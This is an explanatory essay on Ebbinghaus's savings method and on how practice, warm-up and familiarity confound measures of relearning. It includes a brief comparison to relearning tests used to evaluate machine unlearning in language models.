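# Distinguishing item-specific savings from learning-to-learn and warm-up effects

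## What does faster relearning measure, and what else could produce it?

In the psychology of memory, *savings* is the reduction in the time or number of trials a person needs to relearn material, compared with learning it the first time. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the measure in *Memory* (1885) and based his forgetting curve on it. Psychologists have usually read savings as a sign that some trace of the material survived, even when the learner could no longer recall any of it. But faster relearning could also come from practice. Someone who relearns a list of words has already practiced learning lists of words, which would help them learn any similar list faster, even one they had never seen. Machine-learning researchers face a version of the same problem when a language model quickly regains knowledge that its developers tried to remove.

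### The savings method

Over the winter of 2011–12, Joeri Dros, a 22-year-old at the University of Amsterdam, spent about 70 hours repeating Ebbinghaus's experiment on himself. He read rows of thirteen nonsense syllables aloud until he could recite each row once without a mistake, waited between 20 minutes and 31 days, and then relearned them to the same standard. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) reports that the rows he relearned after a day had taken him an average of about 31 repetitions the first time and took about 21 the second.

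The raw savings score expresses that gain as a share of the original cost:

(L − R) / L

Here L is the number of trials, repetitions or seconds it took to learn the material the first time, and R is the number it took to relearn it, in the same unit. The score for the one-day rows is (31.2 − 21.3) / 31.2, or 32%. A score of zero means relearning took as long as the original learning, and 100% means the learner had forgotten nothing.

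Ebbinghaus wanted a finer measure of memory than recall. A person either can recite a series or cannot, but some of the series they cannot recite may be much closer to coming back than others. He gave the example of someone who learns a poem by heart and leaves it for half a year, until no effort brings back more than fragments. The poem is "to all appearances totally forgotten", yet the person will relearn it in noticeably less time than it took at first, so something of it must have lasted. He added that relearning the old poem will also take less time than learning a similar poem of the same length now. This second claim needs its own evidence. The score he went on to calculate compares relearning only with the first learning.

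Savings can appear even when other tests detect no memory. Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, had students learn paired associates such as 17–QUEEN, in which they saw the number and had to produce the word. Two to four weeks later, the students could neither recall nor recognize most of the pairs, but they relearned those forgotten pairs better than they learned comparable new ones.

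There is also a mathematical argument for the raw score. Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, assume that memory strength grows in proportion to learning time and that the learner stops at a fixed strength. If a share s of that strength survives the delay, relearning has to supply only the remainder, so the relearning time R is (1 − s) times the original learning time L. The raw score (L − R) / L then equals s, however strong the memory was to begin with. One of Ebbinghaus's experiments gives some support to the assumption of proportional growth. As he increased the number of repetitions on the first day from none to 64, his learning time on the second day fell almost linearly from 1,270 seconds to 454.

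But the proof also requires the learner to learn at the same rate on both occasions, and people get better at learning lists. Murre and Chessa themselves mention this improvement as one reason psychologists gave up the method.

### What else changes between the two sessions

In *Positive Transfer as a Factor in Memory*, the American psychologist Richard Husband (1947) imagined a person who learns a maze in 600 seconds and relearns it a week or a month later in 300. He argued that the person might have remembered none of the maze, rather than half of it as the traditional reading held, and might simply have gained a better idea of how to tackle mazes from learning it the first time.

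*Learning to learn* is a lasting improvement in learning new material of a given kind, gained by practice on other material of that kind. Because relearning always comes after first learning, learning to learn always favours relearning. *Warm-up* is a short-lived improvement from having just done a similar task. A break removes it, so its effect depends on the schedule. If a participant learns list A at the start of one session and relearns it after two other lists in a later session, warm-up will speed the relearning, and the experimenter may mistake the difference for memory of list A.

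Knowledge of the procedure can help without any practice. A beginner spends the first few trials finding out what the task demands, and someone who returns to it can skip that stage. Husband suspected that much of the gain on a second maze might come from skipping it, and he had some evidence from his own teaching. He once gave a class lecture on the best methods of learning a maze, and when his students learned one later that week, they did about a third better than a group that hadn't heard the lecture. The students were learning that maze for the first time, so memory for its turns cannot explain the difference.

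Familiarity with the separate elements is harder to classify. A student may have forgotten that QUEEN went with 17 but still know that QUEEN was one of the words. That alone makes relearning easier, because the student only has to learn which number goes with each word, not the words themselves. This familiarity is left over from the first session, so it counts as evidence that something survived. But it is a rival cause, like the others, when the question is whether the link between 17 and QUEEN survived.

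Some changes slow relearning and can hide a memory trace. Ebbinghaus learned more slowly late in the day. According to Murre and Dros, he took 5% off his times from the noon sessions and 13% off those from the evening to make them comparable with the morning. Without the evening correction, a list with a true saving of 30% would show a saving of just under 20% if he learned it in the morning and relearned it in the evening. Fatigue can also reduce the measured saving within a single sitting. At his shortest interval, Ebbinghaus began relearning the first series a minute or two after finishing the last, and he noted that his mental freshness declined as he went on.

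Interference, in which material learned earlier makes later material harder to learn, is another such cause. Over the 75 days of Dros's experiment, the time he needed per list rose by an average of 2.67 seconds a day, which Murre and Dros attributed to interference from earlier lists or to fatigue. This drift lowered savings most at the longest interval. After 31 days his raw savings were only 4%, and two of the ten lists took him longer to relearn than they had taken to learn, because he was relearning them under worse conditions. When Murre and Dros corrected for the drift, the 4% became about 14%. We therefore cannot tell from a raw score near zero whether a trace survived.

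### Splitting the gain

To help separate item-specific savings from other effects, the experimenter also gives the learner a comparable new list in the relearning session and counts the trials needed to learn it. Call this number N. Practice, warm-up and tiredness affect the new list much as they affect the old one, but the learner has no earlier study of its items to draw on.

Here is an invented example. A learner needs 20 trials for list A at first, and 12 trials to relearn it a month later. The raw savings score is 8 / 20, or 40%. In the relearning session a matched new list takes the same learner 15 trials. The eight trials saved then divide as follows:

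L − R = (L − N) + (N − R)

8 = 5 + 3

The learner mastered the new list in five fewer trials than list A first took, despite never having seen its items. So five of the eight trials saved on list A are a general gain. The other three are *item-specific savings*, the part of the advantage that depends on having learned list A's particular items. As a share of the trials the learner now needs for a new list, they amount to (N − R) / N = 3 / 15, or 20%, which is half the raw score.

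The same calculation can reveal savings that fatigue has hidden. If the learner comes back tired and needs 22 trials for the new list and 18 for the old one, the raw score is only 10%, but the item-specific score is 4 / 22, or 18%.

Husband did this subtraction with real mazes. After six months, his students took 289 seconds to relearn their old maze or 378 to learn a new one, compared with 575 for the original learning. Of the 286 seconds saved on the old maze, 197 were general and 89 were specific to that maze. The raw savings score is 50%, but (N − R) / N, which compares relearning the old maze (R) with learning a new one (N), is 24%.

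The split always works as arithmetic, but treating its two parts as separate causes assumes that their effects simply add up. In the invented example, suppose that practice has made the learner a third faster at everything and that a fifth of the old memory has survived. Practice alone would cut the 20 trials to 15, and the surviving memory would then cut 15 to 12, which gives the split of five and three. If the memory is counted first, it would cut 20 trials to 16, and practice would then cut 16 to 12, so each would account for four. Both orders end at 12 trials, and nothing in the data favours either.

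Faster learning affects the percentage less than the trial counts. In Murre and Chessa's equation, a faster learning rate reduces N and R by the same factor, so (N − R) / N still equals the share of the memory that survived. In the example, that share is 20% either way, while the raw score has risen to 40%. Real learners may not fit the equation. If practice lets someone learn the easy items in a single trial anyway, a surviving trace of those items can't reduce the number of trials further, so it won't show up in the measure.

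The split also assumes that the two lists are equally hard. The raw score has an advantage here because L and R come from the same list, and Ebbinghaus noticed that a difficult series raised both measurements together. Comparing against a new list removes that protection, and careful construction does not fully restore it. Ebbinghaus drew his syllables by chance from a single pool and still found "almost incomprehensible variations" in how hard the series were to learn. If the new list in the example were hard and took 17 trials, the item-specific part would rise from three trials to five, and the percentage from 20% to 29%, with no change in what the learner remembered. Experimenters can reduce this error by averaging over many lists and by making each list the old one for some learners and the new one for others.

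When N and R come from different people, the two groups must also be comparable. In Husband's one-week experiment, the students who relearned their maze had initially taken 575 seconds to learn it, while those who went on to a new maze had taken only 479 seconds to learn their first. In the later test, the new maze took 350 seconds and the old one 212, which gives item-specific savings of 39%. Scaling up the new-maze time to allow for the relearners' slower start raises the estimate to about 50%.

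The choice of new list also determines whether the benefit of familiar words counts as item-specific or general. If the new list uses fresh words, only the old list has familiar ones, so the three "item-specific" trials include that benefit along with any memory for the associations. If the new list re-pairs old cues with old targets, as Groninger and Groninger's did, both lists have familiar words, and the general part includes the benefit instead.

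### The same ambiguity in language models

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data, called the *forget set*. *Position* (2026) sets out the strict standard that nobody should be able to tell the unlearned model from one retrained without the forget set. *Relearning* is the return of the missing content when someone fine-tunes the unlearned model. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a common test that counts how many passes through the forgotten data the model needs to regain its old accuracy. Evaluators take a small number as a sign that the information was still there, although the survey warns that the count can mislead. This count corresponds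 to R and has the weakness that Husband saw in the relearned maze. An unlearned model keeps its general command of language and its knowledge of related subjects, so it might learn the same facts quickly even if no trace of them remained. Checking this requires knowing how quickly a model that never saw the forget set would learn those facts from the same fine-tuning.

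## How much do practice and warm-up speed the learning of new material?

The general part of a saving, L − N, matters only if people learn a new list noticeably faster than their first one. In the earliest experiment on the question, in 1890, the American psychologist William James timed the memorizing of selections from poems by Hugo and Tennyson, before and after training on other passages, and found little if any improvement. But psychologists who later used lists of syllables or word pairs found that people who learned one unrelated list after another usually got faster. Knight (1974) reviews several decades of this work in *Meaningfulness and Degree of First-List Learning as Related to Transfer*. Some of the improvement lasted for days or weeks, and some seemed to fade within hours.

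### Gains over successive lists

Ward (1937) had people learn 16 lists of 12 nonsense syllables by trying to say each syllable before it appeared. They learned faster as they went through the lists. Melton and Von Lackum (1941) found much the same when people learned one list a day for 28 days.

The longest series Knight describes is by Keppel, Postman and Zavortink (1968), whose participants learned 36 lists of ten word pairs, one every 48 hours, over ten weeks. The early lists brought the biggest gains, and the improvement levelled off only after a great deal of practice. A passing state of readiness could hardly have lasted the two days between lists, so the participants had become lastingly better at learning pairs. Practice on one list makes the most difference to the next when the learner has never learned a list before.

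In the encyclopedia article *Learning*, Kimble, Brogden and colleagues treat steady improvement as typical unless the experimenter designs the lists to interfere with each other. For example, a person who has learned the pair table–bright and must now learn table–lozenge may not get faster at all.

Knight's own experiment indicates the size of the gain. Participants learned two unrelated lists of paired syllables, with brief, intermediate or extended practice on the first. When the syllables were highly meaningful (they readily brought words to mind), the second list took an average of 13.75 trials after brief practice and 10.17 after extended practice. With less meaningful syllables, it took 47.92 and 37.83. Drops of this size between first learning and relearning would give raw savings scores of 26% and 21%, yet none of the participants had studied the second list before.

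These percentages are rough, because Knight used the groups only as a baseline for other comparisons and individuals varied widely, with standard deviations of 5 to 7 trials on the easier lists and 13 to 15 on the harder ones. The percentages probably also understate the full effect of practice, since even the people with brief practice had some. Extended practice helped no more than intermediate practice, after which the averages were 9.08 and 37.83.

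### What people learn from earlier lists

A learner of paired associates must learn to produce the responses, which is hard when they are strings like TOZ, and to attach each response to its cue. In 1964 the psychologist Leo Postman concluded that most of the gain from learning to learn came in attaching responses to cues.

Knight's figures fit that conclusion. With the easier syllables, extended practice on the first list cut errors in the attaching stage of the second list from 15.91 to 6.41, while the number of trials needed to learn the responses fell only from 5.33 to 4.66. With the harder syllables, errors fell from 86 to 60 and response-learning trials from 15.33 to 12.62. Errors fell by a larger proportion than trials in both cases, though the comparison is loose because the units differ.

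Response learning can also improve if the responses are hard enough. Postman, Keppel and Zacks (1968) gave people digits as cues and three-letter strings as responses. A control group had the same amount of practice on a list whose responses were the days of the week, so they got used to the task and practised linking responses to cues but had no new responses to learn. People whose first list had difficult letter strings were ahead of the controls from the early trials of the second list, while those whose first list had easy strings pulled ahead only on later trials. Warm-up is unlikely to explain the difference, because the controls had just done a very similar task.

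Postman and his colleagues suggested several things these people might have learned. They might have found it better to learn the responses before the cues, started running through awkward strings in a fixed order, or got quicker at inventing mnemonics for them. The advantage over the controls shows that practice with difficult responses helped, but not which of these changes was responsible.

People also learn the rules an experimenter uses to build lists. Thompson and Fritzler (1968) used pairs of two-letter items. In one kind of list, a letter from the cue always reappeared in the response; in the other, none did. With either rule, people learned a second list faster when it followed the same rule as the first. Some apparent skill at learning lists can therefore be knowledge of a particular kind of list.

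It is less clear how far the skill carries over to other tasks. Postman and Schwartz (1964) trained people on adjectives or three-letter strings, presented in pairs or in a fixed series, and then tested them on one of these four combinations. People with any of the four kinds of training did substantially better than people with none. The gain was larger when the method (pairs or series) stayed the same, but changing from adjectives to letter strings seemed to make no difference. Postman's later experiments, including the one with the days of the week, did find that the material mattered.

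Similar gains occur in free recall, where people may recall the items in any order. Postman, Burns and Hasher (1970), in *Studies of learning to learn*, trained three groups. One saw the items in a new order each time and recalled them freely, another saw them in a constant order and recalled them freely, and the third had to recall them in the constant order. A constant order made the training lists easier, but all three groups improved by similar amounts from list to list. The training method had no effect of its own on a later free-recall test, but it interacted with instructions about keeping to a consistent order of recall. Thompson and Roenker (1971) used words that fell into categories and found that people did as well on the first trial of the second list as on the last trial of the first, apparently because they had learned to group the words.

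This affects which new lists an experimenter can use to measure the general gain from practice. If people mainly acquire a broad skill, almost any new list of pairs will show it. If they also learn the peculiarities of one kind of list, a new list of a different kind will take them longer to learn than one of the same kind, and the experimenter will mistake some of the benefit of practice for memory of the old items.

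### Warm-up from a task done just before

Warm-up is the short-lived part of the gain. Postman and Schwartz described it as a *set* to learn, a state of readiness that includes a settled posture, a good rhythm of responding and ease with the surroundings.

The idea of warm-up goes back to 1928, when Heron had people learn two lists of syllables a day for three days. They had to attach new responses to old cues, and interference should have slowed them down. Instead, they learned the first list of the second day in significantly fewer trials than the second list of the first day. Heron attributed the improvement to the set that people develop while learning the first list of a day. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the result as Knight describes it. If the set fades overnight, people should do worse on the first list of a new day than on the last list of the day before. A gain across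 the night looks more like the effect of lasting practice, or of interference with the second list on the first day.

Thune (1950) designed a much better test, which kept the total amount of practice the same for everyone and varied only when it took place. Each person had ten trials on list A, which contained 15 pairs. One group had all ten on the first day, another had all ten on the second, and four groups split them between the two days. On the second day, after ten minutes of sorting cartoons, everyone learned list B. People who had done more of their list A practice that day got more list B responses right, and the amount of practice can't explain the difference.

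In a second experiment, Thune replaced the practice list with a colour-guessing task, which gave people nothing to associate. They did better on list B when the guessing came immediately before it. This suggested that the benefit of recent activity didn't depend on learning pairs.

Hamilton (1950) used Thune's procedure and materials to measure how fast the benefit of warm-up disappears, varying the gap between the two lists from 8 seconds to 240 minutes. As the gap grew, performance on the second list fell quickly at first and then more slowly. A learner who returns after a coffee break will therefore have lost part of the benefit, but perhaps not all of it.

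Schwenn and Postman (1967) doubted the colour-guessing evidence because Thune's guessers had learned a list of pairs 24 hours earlier and may have brought lasting habits to list B. Schwenn and Postman gave some people 4 or 10 trials on a list of pairs. Others guessed numbers for 4 or 10 trials, with a similar physical arrangement and similar responses but no pairs to learn. A control group did neither. Everyone then learned ten pairs of adjectives.

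Four trials of real list learning helped as much as ten, and each helped more than ten trials of guessing. In the first experiment, the guessers did not do significantly better than the control group. When Schwenn and Postman repeated that part, ten trials of guessing helped somewhat, but four still did not. They concluded that warm-up contributes little and that nearly all the gain is learning to learn.

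Their objection doesn't fully explain Thune's result. If all of his guessers had already studied the earlier list, as Knight's account implies, that list can't explain why the timing of the guessing mattered. Knight suggests that warm-up and learning to learn may do more together than either does alone. A guessing task might help people get back into a skill they already have but do very little for people who haven't acquired it.

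That possibility matters for savings because people relearning a list have already learned at least one, like Thune's participants and unlike Schwenn and Postman's guessers. Warm-up could therefore help them more than the small effects found in 1967 suggest.

### Telling the two apart by how long they last

Thune (1951) had people learn three lists of ten adjective pairs on each of five successive days. The lists were all different and as unrelated as possible. People improved a lot within each day and much less from one day to the next. Thune attributed the gains within a day to increasing warm-up and the gains between days to learning to learn.

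The reasoning is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose that someone needs 20, 16 and 14 trials for three equally hard lists on Monday, and 18 trials for the first list on Tuesday. Monday's gain of six trials then divides as follows:

20 − 14 = (18 − 14) + (20 − 18)

6 = 4 + 2

The gain of six trials within the first day includes both warm-up and learning to learn. The four trials that the person loses overnight estimate warm-up, and the two that remain on Tuesday estimate learning to learn. Counting all six as warm-up would overstate its effect.

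The two-trial estimate is fairly safe because it compares two cold starts. The four-trial estimate assumes that only warm-up changed overnight, but McVaugh and Postman (1969) argued that interference changes too. If all the lists come from a small pool of similar words, the old pairs will interfere with the new ones. A loss over a break could then come from interference, without any decline in the lasting skill.

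McVaugh and Postman had people learn two lists made up of adjective pairs or number–letter pairs. Some people had the same kind of material in both lists, and others switched. The second list came 3 minutes, 30 minutes or 48 hours after the first. When the material stayed the same, performance dropped markedly, most of all at 48 hours. After a switch, the benefit of the first list declined much less. They concluded that people don't quickly forget how to learn lists, and that interference from similar material accounts for most of the apparent loss.

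The result is hard to reconcile with the view that a break simply removes a general set. A settled posture and a good rhythm should help with both adjectives and number–letter pairs, so losing them should hurt both. Warm-up is still part of the explanation, however. Interference should also be present after 3 minutes, and Knight suggests that warm-up was still helping performance at the two shorter intervals, which would mean that it lasted at least half an hour.

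Raffetto, in *Response and Associative Learning in Warmup*, went further and questioned whether there are two processes. Several investigators had found no improvement within a session when people freely recalled lists of words. Raffetto and Koeppel (1968) found the same with words, but found an improvement with three-letter strings. If people warmed up by settling their posture and attention, they should have improved with words too. Raffetto proposed that people improve within a session only when the task requires them to join things together, whether letters into a response or a response to its cue.

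Three experiments supported this. With three-letter strings, people improved within the session at both learning the responses and associating them, in paired lists and in lists with a fixed order. With words in a fixed order, they improved only at associating them, as Raffetto had predicted, because people already know the words and don't have to learn them as responses. Raffetto concluded that posture and attention are unimportant in verbal learning and that warm-up and learning to learn are probably the same process.

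The argument against a general set is strong, but the case for a single process is weaker. Raffetto counted any improvement within a session as warm-up, including any part that would have lasted until the next day. We can't infer how long the improvement lasts from the fact that people improve only on certain materials. There could be one skill whose effect partly fades, or two processes that both depend on joining things together.

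In a savings experiment, the timing of the benefit from earlier tasks matters more than the number of processes that produce it. The experimenter needs to know how much earlier tasks help the learner during first learning and how much they help during relearning. A benefit that fades overnight will distort the savings score in the same way whether it comes from posture or from a recently used trick for linking pairs.

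### Forgetting or a cold start

In 1948 and 1949 the psychologist Arthur Irion used the idea of set to explain some forgetting. He proposed that people who learn a list have a set for the task by the end of the session and lose it over a day's rest. They then do worse on the list even if they retain every association. If so, some of what psychologists had measured as forgetting was loss of warm-up, and a few minutes on a similar task with different items should restore part of the lost performance.

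Irion's account resembled the usual explanation of warm-up in motor skills, where the effect is easy to see. Kimble and colleagues describe people who practised following a moving target with a stylus. They did much worse on their first trials of the day than on their last trials of the day before, and sometimes needed six to eight trials to recover.

The evidence for the hypothesis is weaker for lists of words. Schwenn and Postman found little benefit from a guessing task that should have created the right set. McVaugh and Postman found that the loss over 48 hours depended heavily on the similarity of the material, which we wouldn't expect if the loss were of a general set. Raffetto's evidence from free recall suggests that with familiar words there may be no warm-up to lose. However, most of these experiments tested the learning of new lists, whereas Irion's hypothesis concerns the recall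 of old ones. Thune's and Hamilton's results are also consistent with some kind of temporary benefit. But the later work casts doubt on the claim that any activity will restore it if it has the right posture and rhythm.

### What each does to a raw savings score

In this invented example, a person needs 20 trials to learn a list when starting cold, and 16 to learn an equally hard list right after two other lists. The person later retains a quarter of the old memory, so relearning takes three quarters of the trials that a new list would take in the same state. The correct savings score would be 25%, but the raw score depends on the schedule. The last column adds a lasting practice gain that makes all learning a fifth quicker by the second session.

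| First learning | Relearning | L | R | Raw score | Raw score with practice gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Cold | 20 | 15 | 25% | 40% |
| Cold | Warm | 20 | 12 | 40% | 52% |
| Warm | Cold | 16 | 15 | 6% | 25% |
| Warm | Warm | 16 | 12 | 25% | 40% |

Warm-up does not distort the savings score when the learner is equally warm on both occasions. If the person learned a list cold and relearned it warm, the score is 40%, although only a quarter of the memory remains. If the person instead learned the list at the end of a busy session and relearned it first thing another day, the score is 6%. Had the person retained a fifth of the memory in this second case, relearning would have taken 16 trials, the same as first learning, and the raw score would have been zero.

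The practice gain raises the score in every row. In the third row, the score of 25% is correct only because the cold start and the practice gain cancel out. An experimenter could not tell this from L and R.

The same calculation in symbols is:

raw score = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − g)(w₂ / w₁)

Here s is the share of the memory that has survived, and g is the lasting reduction in learning time from practice. w₁ and w₂ are the times an unpractised person would need to learn a new list in the learner's state of readiness at first learning and at relearning. If the person has forgotten everything, s is zero and the score should be zero too. But if practice has cut learning time by a fifth (g = 0.2), and the person was not warmed up at first learning (w₁ = 20) but was at relearning (w₂ = 16), the formula gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. For convenience, the formula assumes that the effects multiply. If Knight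 is right that practice and warm-up strengthen each other, their combined effect could be larger.

Warm-up can also change the shape of a forgetting curve. If a person learns each list cold and relearns it after 5 minutes, an hour or a day, they will still be warm from the first learning at 5 minutes, less so after an hour, and not at all after a day. The raw savings score will start too high and fall towards its proper level as the warm-up fades. In Hamilton's experiment, the benefit of warm-up faded fast at first and then slowly, roughly as savings do in a forgetting curve. Someone who plots only the raw scores could mistake this fading for rapid early forgetting of the list.

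An experimenter can deal with much of the warm-up effect by having the learner do the same warm-up task before both sessions. Practice on other lists before the experiment reduces the remaining effect, learning to learn. It lowers g by moving the learner to a flatter part of the practice curve. Researchers replicating the forgetting curve have used such practice, but judging by the 36 lists of Keppel, Postman and Zavortink, a couple of practice lists would not be enough to reach the flat part.

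## How did Ebbinghaus and his replicators rule out practice and familiarity?

Ebbinghaus tried to get past the steep part of the practice curve before he recorded any results, by running preliminary experiments for a long time until he judged that he had stopped improving. He trained again for some days after long interruptions, including the break of about three years before he resumed the work in 1883. He also tried to keep his activities just before each sitting the same, which should have kept any warm-up roughly equal. These precautions make a large practice gain unlikely, but they don't measure it. He came closer to measuring it in an experiment he designed for another purpose.

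### Old syllables in a new order

Ebbinghaus wanted to know whether learning a series links each syllable only to the next one, or also to syllables further on. The German philosopher Johann Friedrich Herbart had argued for distant links that weaken as the distance increases. Ordinary recall can't reveal these weaker links because the strongest link always brings up the next syllable, but a weak link might still save some learning time.

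In each test Ebbinghaus learned six series of 16 syllables. A day later he learned six *derived series*, made by rearranging the same 96 syllables. For example, he skipped one syllable at a time by taking the odd-numbered syllables of a series and then the even-numbered ones (1, 3, 5 … 15, 2, 4, 6 … 16). Other derived series skipped two, three or seven syllables. No syllable kept its old successor, so if learning links only neighbours, the derived series should have taken as long to learn as new ones.

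Ebbinghaus recognized that by the second day he had repeated every syllable many times, which might have made the syllables easier to learn in any order. Some derived series also began or ended with the same syllable as before. As a control, he left the first and last syllables of each series in place, shuffled the other 84 together, and filled the gaps at random. If familiarity with the syllables were enough to produce a saving, the random order should produce one too.

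He ran 11 tests of each kind, spread irregularly over about nine months. Skipping one, two, three or seven syllables saved him an average of 152, 94, 78 and 42 seconds respectively, and the random order saved 12 seconds. An unchanged set of series would have saved about 420 seconds, a third of the time he originally needed.

### Tests without knowledge of the condition

As the results came in, Ebbinghaus began to expect the derived series to go faster, and he worried that this made him concentrate harder on them. So he prepared 30 sheets, six for each kind of derived series, with the original series on the front and the derived ones on the back. He shuffled the sheets and put them away until he could no longer remember which was which. Then he learned the front of each sheet one day and the back the next, and worked out the results only after finishing all 30.

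The four kinds of skipping now saved 110, 79, 64 and 40 seconds, and the random order took him 5 seconds longer. He thought the savings might be smaller because expectation had inflated the first set, or because curiosity about which kind of series he was learning had distracted him in the second. His curiosity also suggests that the blinding was incomplete, since he could start guessing the rule as he read.

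A general distraction would have slowed the random order as well. Subtracting the random-order result from the others removes any effect that was the same for all the series:

| Syllables skipped | First tests: seconds saved | First tests, less random order | Blinded tests: seconds saved | Blinded tests, less random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 140 | 110 | 115 |
| 2 | 94 | 82 | 79 | 84 |
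| 3 | 78 | 66 | 64 | 69 |
| 7 | 42 | 30 | 40 | 45 |

After the subtraction, the blinded savings are smaller only for the series that skipped one syllable. Expectation may have contributed there, but with only six blinded tests of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What the random order rules out

The random-order series can stand in for the new list when we split a saving into its general and specific parts. Over all 17 random-order tests, the average saving was 6 seconds. An unchanged set of series saved about 422, which divides as follows:

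L − R = (L − N) + (N − R)

422 = 6 + 416

The general part, L − N, includes the benefits of familiar syllables, fixed end syllables and any skill gained since the day before. Together these made almost no difference. Ebbinghaus concluded that he already knew the syllables so well that about 32 more repetitions didn't make them noticeably more familiar. This is plausible, because he drew his series from a pool of about 2,300 syllables and reused them when the pool ran out. The 85 derived-series tests alone would have taken him through the pool about three and a half times.

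Warm-up doesn't seem to have helped him either. In 84 tests with 16-syllable series, Ebbinghaus took an average of 191 seconds to learn the first series of a sitting and averages of 206 to 224 seconds for the other five. Interference from earlier series could have hidden some warm-up, but he learned six series on both days, so any warm-up would have affected both days alike.

The near-zero result comes from a man who had spent years with his material, so we can't assume it holds for a beginner. Someone new to a syllable such as TOZ still has to learn it as a response, and may find a shuffled list of old syllables much easier than a list of new ones.

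The average saving in the random-order tests is also imprecise. Individual tests ranged from a saving of 125 seconds to a loss of 131. The average had a *probable error* of 13 seconds, meaning it had an even chance of lying within 13 seconds of the true value. In modern terms, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 35 seconds to a saving of about 45. Even a saving of 45 seconds would be only about a tenth of the saving on unchanged series, so the main conclusion still holds.

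The saving from skipping seven syllables is less secure. Its advantage over the random order is 36 seconds with a probable error of about 15, which is suggestive at best. Ebbinghaus considered the link across seven skipped syllables "fully proved" because the 42-second saving was six times its probable error, but that compares the saving with zero, not with the random order.

The near-zero saving for the random order could also be the sum of two opposing effects. Familiarity with the syllables may have helped Ebbinghaus while the old order interfered, since each syllable would tend to call up its former successor (negative transfer). He had expected the familiar syllables to save a little time. If familiarity saved 60 seconds and interference from the old order added 54, the random order would show a saving of 6 seconds. Relearning an unchanged series involves no such interference, so familiarity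 would account for 60 seconds of that saving rather than 6.

One of his smaller experiments fits this possibility. He read series 16 or 64 times and, the next day, learned derived series that skipped one syllable. He saved about 100 seconds after 16 readings and 161 after 64. He inferred that distant links strengthen more slowly than links between neighbours, but growing interference from the old order would produce the same pattern. He ran only eight tests of each kind, so the difference between the two savings is uncertain. For familiarity to account for the whole 422 seconds, interference would have to add 416 seconds to the random-order tests, a third of the original learning time, which seems far too much.

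### Links between syllables or memory for positions

Later psychologists called the links across intervening syllables *remote associations*. In 1964 Norman Slamecka challenged the idea in *An inquiry into the doctrine of remote associations*. He proposed instead that people learn where each item stands in the list. Ellis found support for this account in *Serial task structure and the doctrine*. The results also cast doubt on using the errors people make when they give an item too early or too late as evidence for remote associations.

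Memory for positions doesn't explain the derived series very well, however. The random order left about three of the 16 syllables in their old places: the two ends and, on average, one more by chance. Skipping one syllable left two in place and skipping two left only one, yet over all the tests these series saved 137 and 89 seconds, against 6 for the random order. Rough memory for position does no better. Skipping two syllables moved them an average of 4.25 places, slightly further than the random order did. Ebbinghaus also learned some series backwards, which moved the syllables eight places on average, and he still saved about 12% of the original time. (A syllable in a reversed series is as far from the nearest end as before, so he might have had some help from that.)

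Another weakness of the control is that the random order mixed syllables from all six series, whereas skipping one, two or three syllables kept each series together. Remembering only which syllables belonged together would have helped Ebbinghaus with the series made by skipping but not with the random ones. Savings declined as the number of skipped syllables rose from one to three, which is some evidence against this explanation, but it rests on fairly few tests. Shuffling within each series would have been a better control. Ebbinghaus might also have noticed the skipping rule and used it.

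People seem to remember both an item's neighbours and its position in a list. *Item-dependent cues in serial order are tracked by the magnitude* describes experiments with rotated lists such as ABCDEF, FABCDE and EFABCD, in which the items keep their neighbours but change position. People learn these more slowly than a list that never changes, but faster than lists that scramble the neighbours too. *The Hebb repetition effect in complex span tasks* describes an experiment by Majerus and Oberauer in which words kept their positions while the words around them changed, and people's recall still improved.

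Slamecka returned to the subject in a 1985 review of Ebbinghaus's work, and Murdock (1985) replied in *The Contributions of Hermann Ebbinghaus* that the negative evidence need not rule out *chaining*, the theory that people remember a series through associations between successive items. The mistake might be picturing an association as a link between two separate items. In some models of memory, the two items blend into a new unit, and a series consists of overlapping pairs (A with B, B with C, and so on). Murdock was defending chaining in general, and his argument doesn't show that Ebbinghaus had linked syllables eight places apart.

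For savings, the dispute is about what kind of memory for order survived. Randomly reordering the syllables separated nearly all the old neighbours and changed most of the positions, and the saving almost disappeared. On either theory, then, Ebbinghaus's saving on an unchanged series depended mainly on the order and very little on the syllables themselves.

### How practice can bend a forgetting curve

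Like warm-up, practice can change the shape of a forgetting curve if it raises scores more at some intervals than at others. Murre and Dros find this problem in Radossawljewitsch's 1907 study, which used intervals of up to 120 days. His participants did all the lists for the five-minute interval in the first few days, then those for the 20-minute interval, and so on. They had no practice beforehand, so they were still getting used to the task when they learned the lists for the short intervals.

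To see how much the order can matter, suppose that a person actually retains 50% of a list after five minutes and 30% after a month, and that practice eventually reduces the number of trials needed to learn a new list from 30 to 20.

If the five-minute lists come first, the person might need 30 trials to learn a list and then improve enough to learn a new one in 24. Relearning the old list takes half of those 24 trials, or 12, so the raw savings score is 60%. By the time of the one-month lists, the person has stopped improving and needs 20 trials to learn a list and 14 to relearn it, a score of 30%. The curve falls by 30 points, although memory fell by only 20, from 50% to 30%.

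In the reverse order, the beginner learns a one-month list first, in 30 trials, and relearns it in 14 after a month of practice on other lists, for a savings score of 53%. The five-minute lists come last and take 20 trials to learn and 10 to relearn, for a score of 50%. The person seems to have forgotten nothing between five minutes and a month.

Some evidence suggests that practice did not distort Ebbinghaus's scores much. He found a saving of 33.7% after one day in 1879–80 and 33.4% in 1883–84. If he had still been improving quickly in the first period, its raw score should have been higher. But this comparison covers only the one-day interval, and improvement has more time to build up over a month.

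Murre and Dros did more to control for practice than Radossawljewitsch had. Before the experiment, Dros learned 14 lists and relearned them after 20 minutes, then learned another 19 without relearning them. Each list had eight rows of 13 syllables, so he practiced on 264 rows, much more than the 36 lists of ten pairs in the study by Keppel, Postman and Zavortink. He also spread the lists for most intervals over the whole experiment, so that none of those intervals had only early or only late lists. He had to learn the lists for the 31-day interval near the beginning because he had only 75 days.

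### Correcting for the time of day

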